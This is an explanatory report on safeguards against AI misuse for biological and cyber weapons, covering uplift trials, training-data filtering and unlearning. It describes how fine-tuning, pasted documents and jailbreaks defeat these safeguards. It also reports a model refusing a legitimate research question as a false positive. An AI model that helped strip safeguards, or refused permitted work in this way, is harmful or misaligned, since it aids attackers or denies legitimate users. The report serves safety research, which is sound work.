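# Matching misuse safeguards to knowledge, planning or execution uplift

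## Three kinds of AI help to attackers and the safeguards paired with them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text. They can answer questions, write computer code and, with the right software, operate other programs. Most of these abilities are dual-use, meaning they can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. The biology used to make a vaccine is also relevant to modifying a pathogen, and a person who finds a flaw in a program can repair it or exploit it. AI developers and governments worry most about a few severe kinds of misuse, chiefly biological and chemical weapons and large cyberattacks. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop or slow such misuse, whether inside the model, around it or in the outside world.

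The usual measure of the danger is uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with AI than with the other means available. A chatbot that recites a textbook gives almost no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Most studies therefore compare people who have a model and the internet with people who have only the internet.

### A reference book, an adviser and a worker

AI can give attackers three kinds of help, or uplift, and a safeguard that stops one kind may not stop another. In knowledge uplift, the AI provides facts or explanations the attacker lacked. In planning uplift, it helps the attacker choose, order, adapt and troubleshoot the steps towards a goal. In execution uplift, it does the work itself, such as writing and running code or placing an order. Execution usually requires an agent, which is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it act as well as answer.

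Suppose someone who has never brewed beer wants twenty litres of pale ale. From a reference book, they can learn that yeast turns sugar into alcohol, that ale yeast works best at around 20 °C and that stray bacteria will sour the batch. Every reader gets the same pages and has to work out which ones apply. An adviser hears that the flat is cold, the only pot holds ten litres and the brew stopped bubbling on the third day, and suggests making two half batches and warming the bucket before buying new yeast. A worker takes the customer's money and door key, orders the malt, and brews and bottles the beer, so the customer may get the ale without learning what yeast does.

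A language model can fill all three roles, and they overlap, since good troubleshooting advice includes many facts. One way to distinguish them is by what the user still has to do. Someone who has received only facts still has to turn them into a plan and carry it out, while someone with a plan only has to carry it out. When the AI also does the execution, the user only has to do what its tools cannot. In brewing, for example, an AI worker can order malt and run a temperature controller, but it cannot scrub a kettle. This limit matters less for cyberattacks, where nearly all the work happens on computers, than for crimes involving biology, where much of the work still happens at a laboratory bench.

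### From training data to the outside world

Developers and others can intervene against requests for harmful help at five points: the training data, the model, the conversation, the tool call and the outside world. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has catalogued most of these interventions and their known limits.

The first safeguard is data filtering, which removes chosen material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The Forum notes that much of this material is dual-use, so removing all of it would make the model much less useful for medicine and security work. It also notes that a model may still gain a dangerous ability by combining information from harmless-looking sources.

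After training a model, developers can use unlearning to alter it so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. They also train models to refuse harmful requests, which leaves the underlying ability in place. The Frontier Model Forum warns that modest fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, may restore unlearned abilities, and that fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo refusal training.

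The next safeguards apply to conversations with the model. Verified access limits stronger capabilities to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. An intent classifier is a separate model that assesses whether a conversation serves a prohibited purpose. In account monitoring, the provider reviews a customer's use over time and can ban the customer. Knowledge missing from the model can also return during a conversation, when a user pastes a document into the prompt or a search tool fetches one. The filter on the training data does not screen this in-context information.

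A model working as an agent issues tool calls, which are instructions to other programs to run code, open a web page or make a payment. Tool permissions limit which programs, networks and files the agent may use and what it may buy. In agent monitoring, a second system reads the agent's messages and tool calls and flags or stops harmful ones.

The last place for a safeguard is outside the AI system. Downstream screening means checking at points where an attacker must obtain something, such as when a company that makes synthetic DNA examines an order before filling it. The check works the same way whichever AI model the customer used, or if they used none.

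Laid side by side, the kinds of help and the places along the chain suggest a natural pairing.

| Kind of help | Role | Safeguards paired with it | Where they act | Why they should fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Reference book | Data filtering, unlearning | Training data, model | A model cannot pass on facts it does not hold |
| Planning | Adviser | Intent classifiers | Conversation | The purpose shows in a run of questions more than in any one fact |
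| Execution | Worker | Tool permissions, agent monitoring, downstream screening | Tool calls, outside world | Work consists of actions, which a system or a supplier can block |

Refusal training, account monitoring and verified access do not have their own rows because they apply to all three kinds of help. Developers usually combine several safeguards so that an attacker has to get past each one.

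The pairing is a hypothesis, and several kinds of evidence could count against it. A model with filtered training data might still plan well once a user supplies the missing document. An intent classifier might react to dangerous topics and hardly at all to purpose, which would make it in effect a safeguard against knowledge uplift. Each of an agent's steps might look harmless on its own, in which case a monitor that checks them one at a time would catch little. If the pairing is right, each safeguard should also do poorly against the kinds of help it isn't paired with.

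### What trials with novices show

The distinction between the three kinds of help matters mainly because one can increase without the others. The best evidence for this comes from biology, where researchers have tested the same sort of person, a novice with a chatbot, on answering questions, writing plans and doing lab work.

Models were already good at answering questions by early 2025. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's model o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Models can also make novices much more accurate. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 people without a biology background on eight sets of computer-based tasks, from multiple-choice questions to coding. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

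AI help with planning came later. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes two early studies of attack planning, one by OpenAI with 100 participants using GPT-4 and the other by the research institute RAND. Neither found that AI gave a significant advantage over the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes later trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The groups with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) (CBRN stands for chemical,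 biological, radiological and nuclear) compares uplift studies and reports a gain of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Sonnet 4. These ratios are descriptive and were not tested for statistical significance.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a similar result in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group using only the internet. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so the effect is clear but its size is uncertain.

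The largest test of whether AI helps people do laboratory work, and not just plan it, is an eight-week trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked without instruction in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The five tasks stood in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The models came from Anthropic,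 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers, so blocking by classifiers cannot explain the result.

The main outcome was completion of the three middle tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). These rates show no apparent uplift, but nine successes in total are weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the novices' success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With the rates they saw in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

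The finer-grained results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with language models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks, which the researchers fitted after seeing the data, estimated a gain of about 1.4 times for a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Even the upper end of that range is well below the fourfold gain that novices showed on computer-based tasks, though the two studies measured different things, so the comparison is only rough. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, which suggests that watching someone handle cells teaches things that text does not.

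Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give good reason to doubt that the models supplied the knowledge and the plan and that participants failed only in execution. With colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND, they re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the language-model group as requesting the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested poor execution. But many of the 56 had requested several candidate pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. That is 41%, about twice the rate that the original count implied. The people who chose correctly may also have been more able, so 41% could overstate the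 ability of the group as a whole.

Choosing the pieces is done on a computer and takes no manual skill, so this report counts it as planning. Models from mid-2025 often gave bad advice on it. The trial's result therefore reflects both weak planning help and the difficulty of bench work, and it doesn't show how much each contributed. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The models that participants had from the start of the trial, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, were more than a year and a half old by the end of 2026. The trial's result is a reasonable baseline for that generation but a poor guide to current models.

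Smaller laboratory studies have not settled whether AI helps novices with hands-on work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees without laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Within two attempts, four of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, as did three of the five who had only the internet. Experts stepped in when participants got stuck, which makes the difference even harder to interpret. Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot, which had eight participants, showed no sign of uplift, though everyone did surprisingly well, including the group without Claude. The company took this as a hint that hands-on skill is less of a barrier than many suppose. However, the protocols were basic, and a model can't improve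 results much on a task that nearly everyone can finish.

AISI reports from its internal studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a language model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. In the Active Site trial, however, heavier use did not predict success in cell culture. The correlation AISI found may arise because persistent people both ask more questions and finish more tasks.

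No published trial appears to have repeated the bench work at this scale with 2026 models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the developer Reflection released in November, describes a small trial of planning help for novices, with no laboratory component and no statistically significant result. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage. The result of a repeat could substantially change estimates of outbreak risk. In a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a future trial showing a fivefold uplift would be associated with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

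Novice trials also leave out cases where the AI does the work. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, tested agents on three kinds of computer-based biology task, including writing code for laboratory robots. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three. In three follow-up experiments, a robot running scripts from OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled DNA with the expected sequences. In the Active Site trial, people following advice from models of the same generation often failed at DNA assembly. The tasks were not identical, and someone still had to own and load the robot, but execution help can get around a lack of manual skill that advice does not remedy. Developers have begun to test for this directly. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of an evaluation that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow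 its newest model can carry out alone.

### Hosted and open-weight models

Where a model runs determines whether a safeguard can work. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers and users reach it over the internet, so every request and answer passes through the provider's systems. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that hold what it learned in training.

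Most of the safeguards along the chain depend on a provider controlling access to the model. Someone who runs a model on a private machine decides which tools it may use and whether to run a classifier or monitor, and has no account to ban. AISI notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals, that users can disable additional monitoring, and that a developer cannot patch a weakness in copies that others already hold. Data filtering and unlearning still apply to those copies because they shape the model's parameters, but how well they withstand fine-tuning and information supplied in context is an open question. Running a model privately does not affect downstream screening.

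AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, so hosting a model does not make it secure. Expert testers needed ten minutes to get around one model's safeguards, but more than seven hours for another model released six months later.

Open-weight models also change the baseline for uplift, because they are now among "the other means available". Reflection's trial compared Beam with Kimi K3, an open-weight model, rather than with the internet alone. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) put a question from legitimate research to several models, about a laboratory technique for studying microbes in patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. An expert molecular biologist gave the best open-weight answers 85%, and Opus 5 75%. One of the 85% answers cost five cents. This was one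 question with one grader, but it shows how a false positive, a harmless use that a safeguard blocks, can send a user to a model with fewer safeguards, and an attacker can switch models in the same way.

Hosted safeguards can still delay misuse while the strongest models stay hosted. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

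## Filtering biology out of training data: the Deep Ignorance models

Data filtering matters most for open-weight models, where few other safeguards hold. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public test of it, and comes from EleutherAI, a research group that trains and releases open models, working with AISI and the University of Oxford. The team trained language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats. They released the study in August 2025 and revised it in February 2026. Several large developers had already mentioned filtering their data for safety, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much of it there was or what difference it made.

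### A word list and a classifier

The filter has two stages, and the first is a deliberately crude keyword search. The researchers used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract technical terms from about 15,000 scientific papers that experts had selected as relevant to biological threats. They then removed terms with no clear bearing on the subject and terms that appeared mostly in general biology papers, which left 6,178. A program searched every training document for these terms, which took very little compute because a text search needs no AI model. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 91% of the total, stayed in the training data without further review.

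On labelled test documents, the list caught about 98% of the relevant ones, but roughly half of the documents it flagged were harmless. To avoid removing those, the second stage uses a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, to estimate the probability that each flagged document contains threat-related knowledge. The team set the removal threshold at about 1%, so a flagged document was kept only if the classifier rated it almost certainly harmless.

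Training ran in two phases. In the first, each model learned from 500 billion tokens of web text (a token is a word or part of a word), and in the second from another 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific writing. The researchers tested two main versions of the filter:

- The "strong" filter used the word list alone in both phases. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the first phase, or about 34.5 million web pages, and 9.36% in the second.
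- The "weak" filter treated the web text in the same way but added the classifier in the second phase, where it removed only 4.96%.

The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, so a shorter training run could not explain a difference in scores. All the models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Running both stages of the filter over all the data would have added 0.83% to the computation needed for training, so the extra computation is a weak argument against this kind of filtering.

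### What the filtered models scored

To measure hazardous knowledge, the team used WMDP-Bio, a set of four-way multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Random guessing scores 25%, but the researchers found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so a model can score well while knowing little. They made two harder versions. One kept only the 868 questions that resisted guessing from the answer choices alone. The other, a "cloze" test with 1,076 questions, measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, so the model never sees the choices side by side. For general ability, the team used MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects) and three tests of common sense and reading.

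| Model | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% | – |

Both filters reduced the model's score on the cloze test to about chance. The effect was smaller on the multiple-choice test, where the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance and the weakly filtered model scored 9 points above. Some of those 9 points may reflect skill at multiple-choice tests, which would explain why the margin nearly disappears on the cloze test. General ability hardly changed, and the weakly filtered model's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading test.

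The unfiltered model did not have much hazardous knowledge, though. The team trained it only until it reached about 50% on the full benchmark. It scored 43% on the harder multiple-choice version, compared with 65% for the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment shows that a filter that takes little compute can remove most of a modest amount of hazardous knowledge, but not how much a model would still learn from many times more filtered text.

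Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found them little better at resisting fine-tuning and more vulnerable to some prompts. Their explanation is that precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a willingness to be rude or to comply with a harmful request requires no special knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes filtering as more effective on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

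### Cheaper classifiers and finer cuts

Anthropic published a filtering experiment in the same month as the first version of *Deep Ignorance*. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and compared six ways of spotting harmful text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written rules, was the most accurate, but running it over an entire training set would have cost too much. A much smaller model, fine-tuned for the job, did nearly as well on test documents and was cheap enough to use.

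At the team's chosen setting, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance and filtering removed 2.9 of them. Scores in general knowledge, prose, code, mathematics and ordinary natural science did not fall significantly. The natural science result is the useful one for judging the filter's precision, since an overly broad filter does most of its damage in chemistry and biology.

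When the researchers filtered the data with a two-step check that combined the small classifier with Sonnet, the resulting model did slightly *better* on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Sonnet had scored highest on the test documents, but language models had written those documents, and real web pages probably differ from them. A developer may therefore have to train a model on the filtered data to find out whether the filter works.

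Both of these projects kept or removed whole documents, which wastes text. An article about hydroponic farming might contain one sentence on foodborne disease, and a document filter must either keep or remove the whole article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. One version of their method leaves the unwanted words in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. The other replaces them with a placeholder. Using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they tried to remove it while keeping biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

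Token filtering reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, but reduced biology ability less. This advantage grew with model size. For the largest model, replacing medical tokens meant that an unfiltered model could have matched its performance on medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the training computation. With document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored around chance.

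Rathi and Radford labelled every token with a classifier of 224 million parameters, using a small fraction of the compute needed to train the main model. Labelling accurately is harder. Their best classifier still disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and the filter quickly became much less effective when they added random errors. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but the model then learns other things somewhat less well. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) aims to make labelling errors matter less by steering the unwanted knowledge into a set portion of the model's parameters during training, then erasing that portion. In a test on Wikipedia text, this removed biology with less damage to the model's other knowledge than filtering did.

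Rathi and Radford also tested the common worry that a model made ignorant by filtering will not recognise the questions it should refuse. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more harmless ones. The model trained on document-filtered data refused harmless requests nearly as often as medical ones.

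### Putting the knowledge back by fine-tuning

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further on the missing subject. To test the effect of such training, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the scientific papers behind the WMDP-Bio questions, for up to 10,000 steps (parameter updates) and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but stayed below the unfiltered model's original score.

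The main comparison was with circuit breaking, a method applied after ordinary training that scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. Before any tampering, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions, but a small amount of fine-tuning returned its scores to the unfiltered level. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid it, while the filtered models' scores stayed unchanged. Deep Ignorance puts filtering's advantage at more than a factor of ten. It found no convincing benefit from adding false biology to the training data on top of filtering.

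EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter article on the same work, claims resistance rather than robustness, since enough good data would eventually teach a filtered model anything. The full study concedes that 10,000 training steps is not very many. Someone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers place more weight on the difficulty of getting the data. Building the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble than this harmless substitute. That difficulty would slow a lone amateur more than a well-funded group, and it would no longer matter once a good dataset had leaked.

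Later work suggests that filtering withstands much less fine-tuning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data of a model with one billion parameters. After fine-tuning on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, the model matched an unfiltered one at predicting medical text. With token filtering, it needed 230,000 tokens. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, document filtering withstood only about 1.5 times as much fine-tuning as RMU, a widely used unlearning method, while replacing tokens withstood 13 times as much as RMU.

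O'Brien and colleagues report resistance to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, while Glarou and Jaggi report a collapse after 100,000. The results probably differ largely because the teams measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about specific facts. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicts the next word of a medical paper, which improves as soon as it picks up the vocabulary and style. The subjects and model sizes also differ. The factual test is closer to what matters for misuse, but neither test shows whether the fine-tuned model could help someone do anything.

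Glarou and Jaggi propose using the removed documents as negative examples. Every 50 training steps, their method adds one step that makes the model worse at predicting medical text. This raised the required fine-tuning to 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times the figure for filtering alone, with little loss of general ability. The gain grew with model size, which is encouraging, but two million tokens is still a small dataset.

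### The open-book test

Filtering fails most clearly when someone pastes a document into the prompt, which, unlike fine-tuning, takes no skill. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of threat-related papers. The models answered each question with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given it.

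This is because the filter removes documents that state particular facts. A model learns from all of its training text how to follow an argument, compare options and draw a conclusion, and more than 90% of that text remained. General scores barely moved for the same reason. In the brewing example, the filter tears the chapter on yeast out of the reference book. An adviser who has never read the chapter can still use it when the customer brings a copy.

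This test is easy, however, because the researchers designed the questions so that a non-expert could answer them with the abstract in hand. The result shows that a filtered model can find and use a supplied fact. Testing a small model without instruction training could not show whether a filtered model can also plan around that fact, by adapting a method or working out why it failed. Still, the filter does not target planning ability, so nothing in the filtering would prevent such planning.

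Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from using the abstracts, so the two defences cover different weaknesses. But no combination of defences held when a model was both fine-tuned and given the abstracts. The pairing is more promising on a hosted model, where users cannot alter the parameters. Because filtered models can still use information they are given, EleutherAI suggests that a provider could keep dual-use facts in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. Rathi and Radford similarly suggest offering a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to approved users.

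### O'Brien's reassessment

By the autumn of 2026, Kyle O'Brien, who led the study with Stephen Casper, thought it had been too optimistic. O'Brien now considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models, because attackers can still fine-tune on the missing material or supply it in the prompt. The 2025 paper reported both problems, and O'Brien does not dispute its measurements, but thinks it should have focused on how filtering fails rather than on what filtering could achieve.

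The 2025 version argued in a footnote that a model with a search tool would probably give an attacker little uplift, since the attacker could run the same search and read the results without the model. O'Brien now thinks this argument relied too heavily on the chatbots of summer 2025. O'Brien already knows how to code, yet reports getting "tremendous uplift" from a group of Claude agents that run experiments around the clock.

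The original argument counted only knowledge uplift. Someone who already has the information can still gain from a system that plans with it or does the work, and filtering does little to prevent either. One person's experience with coding agents is weak evidence about biology, where much of the work happens at a lab bench, but AISI's trial of protocol writing also supports this claim. Both groups could look up the same public information, so access to it cannot explain why the novices with language models did so much better. The trial cannot show how much of the gain came from the models' stored knowledge, which filtering would have reduced. A trial in which novices use a filtered model with a search tool would settle this, but no one appears to have published one.

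O'Brien would prefer an open-weight model that neither learns the dangerous material nor reasons about it when someone supplies it. Nobody knows how to build one that withstands tampering. O'Brien regards this as a scientific problem that scaling up known techniques will not solve, and expects aggressive filtering to eventually stop working as models improve.

### Whether a model can work out what it never read

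Even if nobody supplies the missing documents, a sufficiently capable model with a good grasp of chemistry and biology might rediscover the facts that a filter removes, since scientists once discovered them too. Preventing that would mean removing the general knowledge and reasoning that make the model useful.

The closest direct evidence comes from computer science. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, used unlearning to suppress three models' memory of 20 classic algorithms, one at a time. They then gave the models programming problems that called for the missing algorithm. Without hints, the models recovered only 11 of the 20 between them, and those tended to be simple. With step-by-step hints, the two models trained to reason at length recovered all 20 at least once, and their average success rates rose from about a third of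 attempts to nearly three-quarters. This fits the open-book result, since the models could use information they were given but could not produce themselves.

These numbers do not apply directly to filtered biology. Unlearning may leave traces of the removed knowledge, so some apparent reinventions could be recall. But the models had at most 12 billion parameters, so their failures are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 could do. A model can find an algorithm by reasoning and check it by running the code. Many facts in biology, however, are experimental results, and a model cannot get a missing measurement through reasoning alone. The objection is therefore strongest for general methods and troubleshooting, and weakest for specific experimental findings.

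Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, in the range they tested. This suggests that the larger models were not yet filling in the gaps. But the researchers warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a great deal from the few documents the filter misses. Their example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English pages, which picked up some basic French from stray phrases.

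They also argue that filtering would still help then. A model that has to work out an answer must do much of its reasoning in text, which gives a classifier more to examine than a fact recalled from memory would. This helps only with hosted models, where a provider runs the classifier.

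## Unlearning hazardous knowledge after training: the WMDP benchmark and RMU

Data filtering happens before training, so a developer who finds dangerous knowledge in a finished model could apply it only by labelling the whole training set and paying for a second training run. Deeb and Roger (2024) call this impractical in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Unlearning edits the finished model instead, often with only a few hundred training steps on a small collection of text.

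Researchers first developed unlearning for privacy, to delete one person's records from a model without retraining it. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), Barez, Fu and colleagues still consider this its most workable use, because the data to delete are specific and identifiable. Hazardous knowledge, by contrast, covers whole subjects and overlaps with ordinary science. Unlearning appeals for safety because, if it really removes the knowledge, a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusal) cannot retrieve it.

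### A stand-in for hazardous knowledge

Until 2024, researchers had no public way to measure whether unlearning worked on dangerous subjects. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions are a proxy because publishing truly dangerous ones would help attackers. They cover knowledge that leads up to the hazardous material, borders on it or forms one component of it. Academics and consultants wrote them, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

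The team had one way to test the proxy, which was to compare a model's accuracy on the public biology questions with its accuracy on 122 others withheld as too sensitive to publish. The two were similar both before and after unlearning. This is reassuring, but the test involved only one model, and the withheld questions were also multiple-choice.

Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that a high score does not make a model dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. WMDP therefore mainly tests for knowledge uplift. Some cybersecurity questions require reading code or network traffic, which takes skill as well as memory, but none requires the model to complete a project. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), a paper on unlearning and public policy, adds that the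 format does not allow open-ended reasoning about information that a user supplies.

A low score can also mislead, because the benchmark counts whichever of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability as its answer. A model that breaks down whenever virology comes up will score about 25%, about the same as a model that has never read any virology.

### How RMU works

Li and colleagues published an unlearning method with the benchmark, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). When a language model reads text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations on hazardous text and normal ones on everything else. It does this with two loss terms, which are quantities that training tries to make small. The first is the forget loss:

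$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\left\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The second is the retain loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\left\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

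Training minimises their weighted sum, $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$. The symbols mean the following:

- $D_{\text{forget}}$ and $D_{\text{retain}}$ are the collections of hazardous and ordinary text, and $x_f$ and $x_r$ are passages drawn from them.
- $L_f$ and $L_r$ are the numbers of tokens in those passages, and $t$ is a single token.
- $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the list of activations for token $t$ at one chosen layer, $\ell$, of the model in training. $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ is the same list in an untouched copy of the original.
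- $\mathbf{u}$ is a random direction, a vector of length one that the researchers draw once and then keep fixed. The number $c$ sets how far along it the activations should go.
- $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2^2$ is the squared distance between two lists of numbers, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over passages.
- $\alpha$ sets how much weight to give to preserving ordinary behaviour.

The forget loss is smallest when every token of a hazardous passage produces the same large, meaningless vector, so the later layers receive no useful information about the passage. The retain loss is smallest when the model processes ordinary text exactly as before. The hazardous text consisted of biology papers and passages about hacking from the code-sharing site GitHub, and the ordinary text came from Wikipedia. Changing only layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it was enough.

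An earlier version of RMU, called CUT, pushed activations in a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding. The team found that the effect came from the size of the activations and that a random direction worked just as well. This was an early sign that the method disrupts the model's processing more than it removes its knowledge.

RMU lowered scores on both subjects to close to the 25% expected from guessing, with only a small drop in the average on MMLU, the general exam benchmark. The last two columns show the MMLU subjects closest to the removed material.

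| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 52.4% → 25.9% | 65.0% → 45.0% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 57.2% → 22.3% | 84.0% → 46.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 50.0% → 34.3% | 80.0% → 58.0% |

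This was a large improvement over earlier methods. The three that the team tried on Zephyr-7B left the biology score at 43.8% or higher, and each lowered the MMLU score by about seven points or more.

The average obscures serious losses in subjects close to the target. Two of the three models fell to about chance on introductory virology, which a nursing student might need, and all three lost at least 20 points on computer security. College biology fell by no more than five points. Li and colleagues attribute the losses to the general Wikipedia text, which did not show RMU which virology to keep. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm. They propose giving approved researchers and security staff the original model.

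Ordinary users can accidentally trigger the damage. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) found that models edited in this way can misbehave when an otherwise harmless question contains a single token from the hazardous text.

### Erased or only suppressed

The Center for AI Safety, which helped create WMDP, wrote in its announcement of the benchmark that unlearning methods remove hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether". Li and colleagues had some evidence for this. Simple classifiers trained on the edited models' activations identified the right answers barely more often than chance. An automated search for jailbreaks succeeded against the original Yi-34B within 50 steps but got only gibberish from the edited version after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours. The search used only one prompt per subject, and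 Deeb and Roger cite later work in which people extracted knowledge from RMU models with jailbreaks written by hand.

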